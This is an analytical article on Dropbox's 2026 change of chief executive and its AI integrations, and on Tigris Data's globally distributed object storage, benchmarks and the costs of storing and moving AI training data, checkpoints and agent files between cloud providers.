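### A new chief executive

Dropbox announced on 26 May 2026 that Alkarmi would join Houston as co-chief executive. After a transition period, Alkarmi will run the company alone and Houston will become executive chairman. Reuters' *Dropbox CEO Andrew Houston to step down, insider Ashraf Alkarmi named successor* (2026) reported that the shares fell more than 1% in early trading.

Alkarmi had worked at Amazon and the video company Vimeo before joining Dropbox about 18 months earlier to run its core products. In his email to staff, in Dropbox's *Congratulations to our New co-CEO, Ashraf Alkarmi!* (2026), Houston said he was promoting Alkarmi mainly because that business had improved. He wrote that many people inside and outside the company had doubted that its direction could change, and that Alkarmi had made difficult decisions that were now producing results. He also praised Alkarmi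 for building prototypes with AI tools over the December holidays and pressing colleagues to be more ambitious.

Alkarmi had made his name by repairing the old product, and his August remarks put that work first. But he also said that when he joined, he had not fully appreciated how valuable Dropbox's underlying systems would become as AI spread. These systems store, sync, search and process files and control who may open them. If they were that valuable, Dropbox could use them for more than improving its own subscriptions.

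### Connections to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Dropbox had already begun to open its files to other companies' AI. By mid-July, OpenAI's ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and programming tool Codex could connect to Dropbox, as could Anthropic's Claude, Claude Cowork and Claude Code, and Google's agent, Gemini Spark (Lagonsin, 2026, *Dropbox expands AI integrations with ChatGPT & Claude*).

For example, a marketing manager preparing a product launch can ask ChatGPT to find the plans for previous launches in Dropbox, summarize them, and save the summary in a folder the team can open. ChatGPT can also organize files, create sharing links, and set up requests for other people to send files. It can reach only content the manager already has permission to use. Without the connection, the manager would have to find each document, upload it to ChatGPT, and copy the result back.

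Dropbox announced on 16 July in *The context layer for AI* that use of these partner integrations had grown by more than 200% in the past month, which means it had more than tripled. The company did not give the starting figure or say whether it was counting people, requests or files. The increase could have been from 1,000 uses to just over 3,000, or from one million to just over three million. Products that start with almost no use often grow quickly in their first months.

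Three weeks later Alkarmi told investors that more than 150,000 users had connected to the ChatGPT and Claude integrations. This doesn't supply the missing base, because a person may connect once and never return. Even if all of them were paying users, they would make up less than 1% of Dropbox's paying users. Alkarmi called the number an early signal and said that Dropbox had reached it without much dedicated investment. That is fair, but the number was too small to affect revenue.

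The integrations make more sense as a way to protect subscriptions. Many workplaces use several AI tools, and one team may write with ChatGPT, program with Claude and do research with Gemini. If each tool keeps its own copies of the team's documents, people will soon work from different versions. Dropbox wants to be the independent store for those documents, where any tool can read the current version and save new work. It calls this "portable context", meaning that customers can change AI models without moving their files.

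### Could the AI companies keep the files themselves?

People have doubted since Dropbox's early years whether file storage can support a company of its own. In 2009 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, told Houston that Dropbox was "a feature, not a product", as Heath (2026) recalls in *Dropbox after Drew*. Houston turned down Apple's offer and built a business with more than 18 million paying users. But Apple, Google and Microsoft made storage a feature of their phones, email and office software, so their customers have less reason to pay separately for Dropbox.

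The Next Web's *Dropbox founder Drew Houston steps down as CEO after 19 years* attributes a halving of Dropbox's market value since 2018 to this competition. The comparison makes Dropbox look weaker than it is, because market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and Dropbox has bought back a large part of its shares. The share price rose from $22.19 at the end of 2020 to about $34 in August 2026. Competition may well have limited the company's growth, but the fall in market value is poor evidence of how much.

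AI companies could make the problem worse. A person who drafts, revises and shares a report in ChatGPT may never need to save it in a folder. Letting AI tools read Dropbox files also makes those tools more convenient places to work. The AI companies control their side of the connection, and Dropbox's annual report lists its dependence on devices and applications it doesn't control among its main risks. Google is both a partner, through Gemini, and a direct competitor in storage.

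Alkarmi answered this objection in Dropbox's August remarks, arguing that trusted content becomes more valuable as AI makes intelligence more abundant. An AI tool needs documents to work from, and a business needs to know which version is current, who may see it and who changed it. Dropbox has spent almost two decades building systems for this, and he thinks AI companies would rather use them than build their own.

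The argument is strongest for shared work. A construction company with years of drawings in Dropbox, and different permissions for each subcontractor, would gain little by moving them into one AI company's product, and would find it harder to use another company's model afterward. The argument is weaker for a person working alone, who has no permissions to manage and may care only about the latest draft. Individuals are an important part of Dropbox's business, and the part that grew in 2025.

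Microsoft and Google could also offer an independent home for files, since they have permissions and version histories too and can open their storage to other companies' models if customers demand it. Dropbox's advantage is that it doesn't sell a leading AI model of its own, so it has less reason to favor one. The 150,000 connections show that some customers want to use their files this way, but not yet that anyone will pay Dropbox more or stay longer because of it.

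Dropbox could also sell to the companies that build the AI tools. Tennenbaum said in August that other companies might in time build on Dropbox's content platform. By the end of 2025, just over a million developers had already registered and built applications that connect to Dropbox, and it was receiving more than 75 billion requests a month from software. But these applications typically work with files that Dropbox's subscribers have stored, as when an email program attaches a file from Dropbox. Renting storage to developers is a separate business, with different prices and competitors.

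Tennenbaum said Dropbox would scale its investment in the idea when customers showed that they valued the product and when it earned attractive long-term returns, not "because an opportunity is exciting." Dropbox had no such storage customers of its own, but Tigris had been signing them up for several years.

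## Tigris from its founding to October 2026

Tigris's founders, Ovais Tariq, Himank Chaudhary and Yevgeniy Firsov, ran storage systems at Uber before they started the company. Those systems handled hundreds of billions of requests a day, according to *Hi, we're the Tigris team*, Tigris Data's page about its founders. Fly.io, a cloud company that later hosted Tigris, says in *How Tigris Data Makes Object Storage Screaming Fast, Globally* that the work involved moving petabytes of data across 50 data centers.

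Tigris gives its founding year as 2022, but the company may be slightly older. The Org's page *Ovais Tariq* lists him as chief executive from December 2021, and the early investor Basis Set dates its investment to 2021 in *Tigris Data*.

Tigris Data's first product was a database platform. On an old careers page, the company described it as an open-source "data developer platform" that would spare developers from assembling separate data systems for each application. Chaudhary (2023) explained how the platform arranged records in *How we built our metadata layer on FoundationDB*. The company later archived the platform's code and marked it as a prior version of Tigris.

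By February 2024 Tigris had switched to object storage. It kept FoundationDB, the database underneath its old product, to store metadata. The new service opened to the public on Fly.io, which runs developers' applications on servers in many cities. Fly.io's customers could create a Tigris bucket with one command. Fly.io had not wanted to build a better S3 itself, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Fly.io — Globally Distributed Object Storage with Tigris* (2024).

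A month later, on the eighteenth anniversary of S3's launch, Tigris announced a seed round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tariq (2024), in *Announcing Tigris Seed Round led by Andreessen Horowitz*, argued that an S3 bucket is stuck where its owner creates it. If the bucket is in Virginia, people on the East Coast get their files quickly and people in Washington state don't. He did not say how much the company had raised. Tigris already had other investors. Robby and Tim, in *Episode 58* of their podcast, name Basis Set and General Catalyst as backers of the database platform.

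In October 2025 Tigris raised another $25 million. Spark Capital led the round and Andreessen Horowitz invested again, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tigris Data raises $25M for its AI-optimized cloud storage service* (2025). Tariq planned to spend part of the money on hardware. Tigris had at first run on Fly.io's machines and kept some data in outside object stores, but Tariq wrote in *Tigris Raises $25M to Build the Storage Layer for the AI Era* (2025) that it now operated its own infrastructure, which gave it control over cost and performance. Dropbox had moved off Amazon for similar reasons a decade earlier.

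Tariq named five customers in that post. Three were AI companies: fal, which runs generative models for other developers, and Krea and Hedra, which make creative tools. The other two, Fly.io and Beam, were cloud providers. *2025*, a review of the year (Tariq, 2026), added Railway, which sells its own storage buckets that run on Tigris. A platform like Railway can bring in many small customers at once, and a single company like fal could account for a large share of the data.

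Tigris never published its revenue, profits or losses, the number of paying customers, or the amount of data they stored. Tariq wrote in January 2026 that growth had "exploded" but gave no figures. The company's *Engineering blog* mentions "millions of buckets", but that is a poor measure of customers or data, because one customer can create thousands of buckets and a bucket can be empty.

### From a put request to a stored object

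Tigris runs data centers in cities including San Jose, Chicago, Frankfurt, London and Singapore. Each region has gateways that receive requests, a cache, a block store that holds objects' bytes for the long term, and its own FoundationDB cluster for metadata. Chaudhary summed up the design as "exciting ways to arrange metadata with boring ways to store data" in *Building a global object store on FoundationDB*, a talk he gave as the company's chief technology officer.

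FoundationDB is an open-source database that Apple and Snowflake also use. It keeps records sorted and groups changes into transactions, so that either all the changes in a group take effect or none do, even if a machine fails halfway through.

Suppose an image generator running in Frankfurt sends a put request with a new picture, "2026/11/cat.png". The request goes to the nearest gateway, also in Frankfurt, which checks that the sender has permission. Tigris writes the picture's bytes to the block store, then starts a FoundationDB transaction that records the object's name, size and location, updates the indexes used for searching, and lists jobs to do later, such as sending the metadata to other regions. When the transaction commits, Tigris sends the image generator a success response.

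This order makes crashes less harmful. If a server fails after writing the bytes but before committing the transaction, it leaves bytes that no record points to. If it committed the transaction first, a crash could leave a record of a picture that doesn't exist.

Tigris keeps its list of jobs in FoundationDB along with its records, a method it adapted from Apple. If the list were in separate software, as it is in many systems, the database could accept a new record while the job list failed, and other regions might never receive the record. A worker program claims each job for a limited time. If the worker crashes, its claim expires and another worker takes over. This means a job can run twice, so Tigris designs its jobs to be safe to repeat.

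In a global bucket, the default kind, Tigris sends only a new file's metadata to every region. A picture stored in Frankfurt stays there until someone elsewhere asks for it. Magic Pocket, by contrast, copies new data to a second location right away.

### From a get request on another continent

When a program in Singapore requests the picture, the local gateway looks up its record in Singapore's FoundationDB cluster. If the bytes are already in the Singapore cache or block store, the gateway sends them from there. Otherwise, it fetches them from Frankfurt, sends them to the program, and queues a job to store a copy in Singapore for later requests. If most requests continue to come from Singapore, Tigris eventually moves the object there, according to Tigris Data's *Bucket Locations*.

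Customers can also have Tigris fill caches as soon as they upload an object. Tigris Data's *Architecture* says that waiting for the first read is enough for most uses and costs less.

This arrangement suits companies that rent GPUs wherever they can get them. A developer running a model in Virginia might find cheaper GPUs in Singapore. The first machine there must copy the 140-gigabyte file of weights across the Pacific, which takes almost two minutes even at 10 gigabits per second. Later machines can load the local copy. With a bucket fixed in Virginia, every machine would wait for the long transfer unless the developer set up a second bucket and kept the two in sync.

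Requests for objects that don't exist are slow in a global bucket. A region such as Singapore may have no record of a new object because its metadata hasn't arrived yet, so Tigris checks other regions before reporting that the object doesn't exist. The check can add several hundred milliseconds. An AI agent that keeps looking for another agent's output file would face this delay on every request until the file appears.

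The default also gives less protection against losing a whole region. Tigris Data describes a global bucket as holding a single copy of the data, with more copies added as people read it elsewhere. The company says the data remains accessible from any surviving region, but an object that no one has read elsewhere may be stored only in the failed region. For data that must survive a regional outage, Tigris recommends a bucket that keeps copies in several regions from the start.

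Tigris stores the contents of very small objects directly in the metadata record, so a read needs one database lookup and no trip to the block store. Tigris copies metadata to every region, so a small object's contents can go with it. At the 2024 launch, this applied to objects under about 128 kilobytes, according to sysdesign-wiki. The method is useful for AI datasets with millions of captions or thumbnails, but it makes the database larger and sends copies to regions where they may never be read.

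### When two regions disagree

Metadata takes time to travel between regions, so if the image generator replaces "cat.png" in Frankfurt and a program in Singapore reads it a moment later, the program may still get the old picture. Engineers call this eventual consistency. Under strong consistency, every read returns the latest successful write. A global bucket is strongly consistent for requests within one region and eventually consistent between regions.

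Tigris's estimates of the delay vary. *Consistency*, part of Tigris Data's documentation, gives it as typically under a second. *Conflict resolution is “fun”* (Iaso, 2026), an article by a Tigris engineer, puts it at a few seconds, though it can reach minutes if too many objects change at once.

Programs in two regions can also change the same object before either region has received the other's change. Tigris keeps the change with the later timestamp. The timestamps come from its servers' clocks, which are usually accurate to about 10 microseconds. Tigris can't use FoundationDB's version numbers instead because they aren't comparable across clusters.

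That was not always accurate enough. Iaso describes a customer who uploads a file in Chicago and immediately deletes it. The server that handles the upload has a slightly fast clock, so a second server gives the deletion an earlier timestamp than the upload. Chicago removes the file, but Singapore ignores the deletion because it appears older than the file. A program that requests the file from Singapore still receives it.

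To fix this, Tigris now compares the two timestamps before it accepts a deletion. If the deletion appears older, Tigris reads the clock again every 100 milliseconds, up to five times. If the order is still wrong, it returns an error, so the customer at least knows that the deletion failed. Iaso doesn't say how many files had come back this way.

Conditional requests, the usual way to stop programs from overwriting each other's work, are also less reliable in a global bucket. If a program on another continent has just changed the file, Tigris may check the condition against the old version and allow the overwrite. Developers who depend on these requests across regions need a different kind of bucket.

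### Choosing where data may go

Tigris had at first offered a simple way to restrict objects to one region. Myriel (2026), in *Introducing Multi-Region and Dual-Region Buckets*, announced a fuller set of choices that March:

| Bucket type | Where the bytes are | A read from another region just after a write | If a region fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Near the first upload, then wherever people read them | May be out of date | Copies elsewhere remain available |
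| Multi-region | Two or more regions that Tigris picks within the US or Europe | Up to date | Other regions take over |
| Dual-region | Regions that the customer names | May be out of date | The other region takes over |
| Single-region | One region that the customer names | Up to date | No second region takes over |

Global buckets were Tigris's original selling point and are still the default, but Myriel recommends multi-region buckets for most new production work, though they cost a quarter more per gigabyte. For many applications, reading the latest version and surviving an outage apparently matter more than having data move to wherever in the world it is being read.

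In a multi-region bucket, one region acts as the leader. Tigris commits each write there first, then sends it to the other regions in the group and waits for at least one to confirm, which makes writes slower. If the leader commits a write but no other region responds, Tigris reports an error to the customer. However, the change is still in the job list, so Tigris delivers it later and the "failed" write appears in every region.

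A program that uploads the same file again will be unaffected. But a program that has reported the failure to its user will have given false information, and one that tries again to create the file only if it doesn't exist may get a second error. Iaso acknowledges the problem and says that the S3 format has no good way to report a partial failure. Tigris might add its own way to report one if the problem occurs in practice.

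Some customers choose a location for legal reasons. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU. Myriel warns that a global bucket could break those rules by caching user records in Singapore or Virginia, and suggests instead a European multi-region bucket, which stores data in Amsterdam and Frankfurt.

The restriction covers the contents of objects but not their names, or keys. Tigris sends keys, sizes and bucket settings to all its regions, whatever the bucket type. If a clinic stored a file in Frankfurt as "patients/maria-lopez/biopsy.pdf", the report would stay in Germany, but the patient's name and the fact that she had a biopsy would go to every region. Metadata that customers add can also go to nearby backup regions, which for Frankfurt include London, outside the EU. Customers with strict obligations would do better to use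 random keys and keep patients' names in their own database.

### Snapshots and forks

In 2025 Tigris introduced snapshots and forks, two features that suit AI agents particularly well. A snapshot preserves a whole bucket as it was at one moment. A fork is a new bucket that starts with the contents of a snapshot and can then change independently. S3 versions each object separately, so restoring a whole bucket to an earlier time means finding the right version of every object.

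*Immutable by Design* (Chaudhary, Iaso and Schilling, 2025) explains how the features work. In a bucket with snapshots enabled, Tigris adds a new record for each change to an object, with the time in the record's key, and never overwrites the earlier ones. To delete an object, it adds a marker showing that the object is gone.

Tigris numbers each version by subtracting the time it was saved from a fixed maximum. Newer versions get lower numbers, so FoundationDB, which sorts keys from low to high, always puts the newest version first. If the maximum were 100, a version saved at time 40 would get the number 60, and one saved at time 70 would get 30. The actual times are in nanoseconds since 1970 and will reach the maximum in about 2550.

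A snapshot is then just a timestamp. To read an object from the snapshot, Tigris looks for the newest version of that object from that time or earlier. Creating a snapshot of a bucket with a billion objects takes no longer than creating one of an empty bucket, because Tigris only has to save one number.

A fork records which bucket and snapshot it came from. When a program reads an object in the fork, Tigris first checks whether the fork has its own version. If not, it looks in the original bucket as of the snapshot. Tigris writes changes only to the fork. When someone forks a fork, Tigris may have to check several buckets in turn, so long chains of forks could slow down reads.

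Suppose a company wants 50 agents to try different ways of cleaning up a 2-terabyte dataset. Giving each agent a full copy would take 100 terabytes. If each agent gets a fork instead and changes one gigabyte, the total is 2.05 terabytes. The agents can't overwrite one another's work, and an agent that deletes everything in its fork leaves the original untouched. The company can keep the best result and delete the other 49.

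When Tigris described the design in November 2025, customers could not enable snapshots on existing buckets, so they had to create a new bucket and move their data into it. Buckets with snapshots also did not support automatic deletion of old objects. Since these buckets keep earlier versions, an agent that saves and deletes many temporary files could leave a lot of unwanted data behind.

### Speed tests

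Tariq's *Small Objects, Big Gains*, published by Tigris, compares Tigris with Amazon S3 and Cloudflare R2, another object store with no egress fees. The test used a 32-core machine in Oracle's San Jose data center to upload 10 million one-kilobyte objects to each service, then perform a million more operations, 80% of them reads and the rest writes. All three services stored the data in the western United States.

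| | Tigris | Amazon S3 | Cloudflare R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to upload 10 million objects (hours) | 1.9 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| 90% of reads finished within (ms) | 7.9 | 42.0 | about 199 |
| 90% of later writes finished within (ms) | 16.5 | 41.2 | 681 |
| Reads per second | 3,310 | 892 | about 170 |

Tigris advertised these results as reads 5.3 times faster than S3's and 86.6 times faster than R2's. The R2 figure is almost certainly a mistake. Tariq's results list the same numbers for R2's reads as for its writes, including the 681 milliseconds, but his discussion of the reads gives about 199 milliseconds. R2 completed the million operations in 4,705 seconds, and 80% of them were reads, so it averaged about 170 reads a second. That matches the discussion, but the list has 42.6 reads a second. With the corrected time, Tigris's reads were about 25 times faster than R2's. Tariq repeated the 86.6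 figure in his review of 2025.

The comparison with S3 has no such error, but the test suited Tigris. One-kilobyte objects are small enough to fit in Tigris's metadata records, and the test machine was in the same city as one of its regions. A program running inside Amazon's network might also reach S3 faster. Tigris Data defends the use of an outside machine in *Performance Metrics*, saying that many of its customers rent computing from several providers.

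Prisma, which makes tools for developers, ran a more informative test while choosing storage for its own hosting service. The test used 10-kilobyte files in six regions, with a program that lets agents treat object storage as a filesystem. Each run made 1,000 reads and 1,000 writes, one after another. With 5 gigabytes of files, Tigris took an average of 266 seconds and R2 took 861. Prisma used one global Tigris bucket for all six regions and a separate R2 bucket near each.

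Prisma also timed single requests from Frankfurt. Tigris's median read took 14 to 18 milliseconds, compared with 32 for S3 and about 85 for R2. But roughly 1% of Tigris's reads took more than 300 milliseconds. If these slow reads occur at random, an agent that reads 200 files in a row would have about an 87% chance of hitting at least one. It would probably still finish sooner than with S3, because the other reads are much faster. The delays matter more when a person is waiting for one particular file.

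For larger files, S3 was steadier. Prisma uploaded and downloaded a 50-megabyte object 100 times. S3 averaged 91 megabytes per second for uploads and 83 for downloads, while Tigris averaged 60 and 81. S3's upload speed stayed between 82 and 93, while Tigris's ranged from 20 to 96. Neither test included files close to the size of a large model's weights, though Tigris markets itself partly as a place to store them.

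### Outages and complaints

Tigris aims to be available 99.99% of the time, the level Dropbox reported for Magic Pocket in 2016. In October 2024, Tigris made its internal availability measurements public. While preparing the announcement, *We're making our availability metrics public*, its staff noticed that a temporary metadata failure had stopped some users in one region from writing files. The company changed its software to send requests to the nearest working region when metadata fails in one. These requests take longer but should still succeed.

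Tigris calculates availability by dividing successful requests by all requests it receives. A request counts as a failure only if Tigris's servers return a server error, so correctly reporting that a file doesn't exist counts as a success. This measure is stricter than counting the service as "up" whenever some requests work, but it excludes requests that never reach Tigris.

A user on Fly.io's forum may have had this problem. In *Tigris bucket APIs failing?*, the user could not upload files or load the dashboard and asked whether Tigris was down. Tigris replied that there was no outage and asked for details. The user then tried a VPN, which sends traffic by a different route, and came to suspect their home internet provider.

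Another customer's uploads timed out while Tigris's status page looked normal. In that case Tigris did find a fault. A capacity shortage in London had slowed the database, and some transactions had timed out. A few forum posts aren't enough to tell how common such failures are, and Tigris measured the 99.99% figure itself.

Iaso's September 2026 article suggests that capacity was still a concern shortly before the sale. Each region had one FoundationDB cluster holding every customer's metadata, and every change in every bucket had to pass through the same replication system. If one large customer changed millions of objects at once, other customers' updates could arrive late too. Tigris planned to divide its customers among several clusters and perhaps give the largest their own. When Tariq announced the sale to Dropbox two months later, the first benefit he mentioned was that Tigris could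 plan better for growing capacity needs.

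## What AI workloads ask of storage, and what it costs, 2024 to 2026

The capacity Tigris needs depends on how its customers use their data. AI developers use storage in four main ways: they read training data, save a model's progress during training, load finished weights onto many machines, and keep the files that agents create. A service that handles one of these well can be slow or expensive for another.

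### Reading training data

Training text takes up less storage than people tend to expect. A language model is trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about four bytes each in English. Fifteen trillion tokens, roughly what the developers of large open models used in 2024, come to about 60 terabytes. If training lasts 60 days and uses each token once, the GPUs together read about 12 megabytes a second, which a good home internet connection could deliver.

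Images and video need far more than text. An hour of high-definition video, compressed to 5 megabits per second, takes up 2.25 gigabytes, so a million hours take up 2.25 petabytes. Reading all of it once in 30 days requires almost 870 megabytes a second, 75 times the rate for text. Since many of Tigris's customers generate images and video, the figures for video are probably closer to what they need to train models.

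The order of the reads also matters. Developers usually shuffle their examples so that a model doesn't see thousands of similar ones in a row, which scatters the reads across the disk. A hard disk takes about 10 milliseconds to move its heads for each scattered read, so it can fetch around 100 images a second. If each image is 100 kilobytes, that's 10 megabytes a second. The same disk can read more than 200 megabytes a second when the data is stored contiguously.

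Developers avoid this problem by packing examples into larger files of perhaps 100 megabytes. Their software reads the files in random order, each from start to finish, and mixes the examples in memory. The shuffle is slightly less thorough, but the storage service receives one large request instead of a thousand small ones.

### Saving a model's progress

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Developers need checkpoints because large training runs fail often. If a run uses 10,000 GPUs and each breaks down once every five years on average, one will break down about every four and a half hours. A single failure can stop the whole run, which then has to restart from the last checkpoint.

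A checkpoint is much bigger than the finished model because, besides the weights, it contains running averages that the training program uses to calculate how far to adjust each weight. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes up around 14 bytes per weight, so the 70-billion-weight model that takes up 140 gigabytes when finished needs almost a terabyte for each checkpoint.

The storage service is quiet for long periods, then gets sudden bursts of traffic. If training pauses while the checkpoint is written at 10 gigabytes a second, every GPU sits idle for about 98 seconds. Pausing once an hour wastes 2.7% of the run. At 100 gigabytes a second, the pause is about 10 seconds. Many developers avoid most of the wait by copying the checkpoint into the machines' own memory, then sending it to storage while training continues.

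Saving less often would also reduce the pauses, but each failure would lose more work. With hourly checkpoints, a failure destroys half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 GPU-hours on 10,000 GPUs. So developers save often and delete most of what they save. A month of hourly checkpoints for this model would fill about 700 terabytes, almost none of which would ever be read.

### Loading weights onto many machines

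A company that runs a finished model for the public has the opposite problem, because many machines need to read the same files. Suppose it starts 100 machines to handle a busy evening, and each loads the model's 140 gigabytes of weights, for a total of 14 terabytes. If each machine has a 10-gigabit connection and the storage service can fill all of them at once, they finish loading in about two minutes. If the service can send only 100 gigabits a second in total, the last machine finishes after about 19 minutes, and the company pays for idle GPUs in the meantime.

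Every machine loads the same files, so a nearby cache like Tigris's works very well here. The machines can also copy the files from one another. Either way, the long-distance link carries 140 gigabytes instead of 14 terabytes.

### Keeping the files that agents create

Agents create many small files, such as notes, scripts, search results, and drafts. They often read one file before choosing the next, so the delay before each file starts to arrive matters more than the transfer speed.

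AWS designed S3 Files, its filesystem layer over S3, around this difference. According to AWS's price page, *Amazon S3*, S3 Files by default copies only files of up to 128 kilobytes onto faster storage when a program uses them. It serves reads of a megabyte or more directly from S3. The faster storage costs $0.30 per gigabyte a month, about 13 times S3's standard rate, but customers pay that rate only for data in active use. In AWS's example, an application reads 10 gigabytes, of which only 0.6 come from small files.

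Small files also shift customers' bills from storage to requests. Suppose a group of agents writes a million 10-kilobyte files and reads each one five times. S3 would charge 23 cents to store the 10 gigabytes for a month, but $5 for the million writes and $2 for the five million reads, so the requests would cost 30 times as much as the storage. Tigris charges the same for writes and slightly more for reads, which would bring the cost of requests to $7.50. Backblaze, an American storage company, charges nothing for either.

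Deleting files quickly may save less than a developer expects. Tigris and Cloudflare both bill for storage based on each day's peak, so a terabyte that an agent deletes after an hour costs as much as one it keeps until midnight, about 67 cents at Tigris's rate. Backblaze measures storage by the hour instead.

### Why the chips are often somewhere else

Developers can store data almost anywhere but have less choice about where they get GPUs. When GPUs are scarce, the choice depends on which provider has some free, which may change from month to month. Prices for the same chip also vary between providers. Large jobs can move to wherever the chips are cheapest, provided the data can be moved too.

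Specialised AI clouds, sometimes called neoclouds, have made the separation more common. Companies such as CoreWeave mainly rent GPUs and offer fewer other services than AWS. A developer may therefore train a model on CoreWeave but keep the application, its user accounts and years of files on AWS.

Tigris is one of several companies trying to store data for customers who move their computing between providers. Backblaze, for example, gives customers unlimited free egress to CoreWeave and Vultr, another company that rents GPUs, according to its *B2 Cloud Storage Pricing*. It also sells B2 Overdrive, a faster version of its service for AI training and similar work.

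### 100 terabytes, read once by another provider

The table compares what storage providers would charge a developer who uploads 100 terabytes of training data, keeps it for a month, and reads all of it once with GPUs at another provider. The data is packed into a million files of 100 megabytes each. Prices are 2026 list prices in US dollars, and 100 terabytes is counted as 100,000 gigabytes at every provider.

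| | Storage | Requests | Egress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | 2,250 | 5 | 7,791 | 10,046 |
| Cloudflare R2 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Backblaze B2 | 695 | 0 | 0 | 695 |
| Tigris | 2,000 | 5 | 0 | 2,005 |

S3's rates fall as use rises. flagbase.dev's *Amazon S3 Pricing*, a price tracker, lists storage at 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for the first 50 terabytes and 2.2 cents for the next 50. Amazon doesn't charge for the first 100 gigabytes of egress each month. Egress then costs 9 cents per gigabyte up to 10 terabytes, 8.5 cents for the next 40, and 7 cents for the 50 after that. For a developer with 100 terabytes of storage and 100 terabytes of egress in a month, egress makes up 78% of the combined charge.

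Cloudflare's *Pricing* page for R2 lists a flat rate of 1.5 cents per gigabyte with free egress, and the monthly allowance of free requests covers all two million in this example. Backblaze charges $6.95 per terabyte and normally includes free egress of up to three times the amount a customer stores, which is enough to read all the data once.

Tigris's advantage over S3 comes almost entirely from egress. On storage alone it is only 11% cheaper, and it costs a third more than Cloudflare and almost three times as much as Backblaze. Its price here is for a global or single-region bucket. A multi-region bucket would cost $2,500 for storage, more than S3 charges for keeping data in one region. (Tigris also counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than a billion, so its actual bills may be a little lower than in the table.)

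A cheaper storage class wouldn't save much. Tigris's infrequent-access class halves the storage charge to $1,000 but adds a cent for every gigabyte read, so one full read brings the total back to about $2,000. With the same read, Cloudflare's similar class would cost more than its standard one.

The results depend on how often the developer reads the data. Five full reads in a month would raise S3's egress charge to $28,791. They would also exceed Backblaze's free allowance by two reads, which at a cent per gigabyte would raise its bill to $2,695. Backblaze would then cost more than Cloudflare or Tigris, unless the GPUs were at one of its partners. Backblaze's B2 Overdrive, which has unlimited free egress, starts at $15 per terabyte, the same as Cloudflare.

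File size also affects the cost. If the same 100 terabytes were a billion separate images of 100 kilobytes, the requests to upload and read each image once would cost about $5,400 at S3, $5,500 at Tigris and $4,850 at Cloudflare. Backblaze would still charge nothing for requests, because it made standard requests free on 1 May 2026. For a developer who can't pack small files together, request prices could matter more than the difference in storage prices.

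Egress fees are also less of a barrier to large jobs than they may appear from the table. If another provider rents GPUs for $1 an hour less than AWS, the $7,791 fee cancels the saving on the first 7,791 GPU-hours. A job on 1,000 GPUs passes that point in under eight hours, while one on eight GPUs takes about 40 days. A developer with a large job can pay the fee, copy the data once, and read the copy as often as necessary. The fee discourages small jobs more, along with jobs that constantly need fresh data.

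### The same data with the chips next to it

If the developer rents GPUs from AWS in the same region as the S3 bucket, Amazon charges nothing to move the data between them, and S3's bill falls from $10,046 to $2,255. The other three services cost the same as before, because AWS doesn't charge for data arriving from the internet. Tigris is now only $250 cheaper than S3.

Idle GPUs could quickly use up that $250 saving. Data from outside AWS travels a longer and possibly slower route. At 10 gigabits per second, 100 terabytes take more than 22 hours to arrive. A cluster of 64 GPUs at $3 an hour each costs $192 an hour, so an extra 80 minutes of idle time would cancel the saving. If the training program reads data slowly enough for the connection to keep up, Tigris remains slightly cheaper. Backblaze, at $695, would stay cheaper through a longer delay.

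Free egress from a storage company also covers only data leaving that company. If GPUs at AWS save checkpoints to Tigris, Amazon charges for the data leaving its network. At 9 cents a gigabyte, sending a 980-gigabyte checkpoint would cost about $88. Sending one every hour would soon cost more than storing them. A developer using AWS GPUs would do better to keep checkpoints in S3 during training and send only the finished model elsewhere.

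When the GPUs and the bucket are both at AWS but in different regions, Amazon charges for the transfer. In its pricing examples, the rate is 1 cent per gigabyte between Virginia and Ohio and 2 cents between Oregon and Virginia, so a full read of a 100-terabyte dataset would cost $1,000 or $2,000. Tigris charges nothing for transfers between its regions.

### Discounts, waivers and the law

Large customers rarely pay list prices. AWS asks customers who transfer more than 500 terabytes a month to contact it, and Tigris offers custom prices for larger workloads. Backblaze gives discounts for volume and for commitments of one to five years. If AWS halved its egress rates for the developer in the example, the S3 bill would still be about $6,150, three times Tigris's. But a large company might save more from a discount on its whole AWS account than from moving one dataset to a cheaper provider.

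Tigris also qualifies its offer of free egress. On its price page, it tells customers with "extraordinary" bandwidth needs to contact its sales staff. Tigris has to pay for its network connections, and a customer who stores 100 terabytes and reads all of it five times a month moves five times as much data over them as one who reads it once, but pays Tigris almost the same. Free egress is easiest to offer when most customers read moderately, but it also attracts heavy readers.

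In 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each began waiving egress fees for customers moving all their data elsewhere. These waivers don't help the developer in the example, who wants to keep the data at Amazon and process it somewhere else.

The European Union's Data Act goes further. Since September 2025, it has barred cloud providers from charging customers more for switching than the switch costs the provider. As adopted, it bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. When a customer uses two providers side by side, however, the first can still pass on the cost of sending data to the second. AWS tells customers in the EU that they can ask for lower transfer rates for "eligible use cases" under the Act, but its price page doesn't list a rate.

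If side-by-side transfers became much cheaper in Europe, Tigris would lose part of its price advantage over S3 there. It would still offer forks and automatic copies in several regions. American developers have no comparable legal right to a lower fee, so the starting price for most of the market remains 9 cents a gigabyte.

The AI clouds may be harder competition. CoreWeave sells both GPUs and object storage, so customers can keep their data near the chips. It can afford to make little profit on storage if that brings in GPU customers, who spend far more on computing. In the example, 64 GPUs at $3 an hour each would cost about $138,000 for a 30-day month, compared with $2,005 for Tigris's storage. Developers who use only CoreWeave have little reason to add a separate storage company, but those who rent from three AI clouds in a year would have to move their data each time, and may prefer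 to keep the main copy with a company that doesn't sell GPUs.

### Disks become scarce

All these companies have to buy disks, and by late 2026 disks had become expensive and hard to get. In June, Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) cited the Japanese newspaper Nikkei as saying that contract prices for hard disks had risen for five quarters in a row and that the increases were getting larger. Manufacturers were giving data centers priority, which left too few ordinary disks for other buyers.

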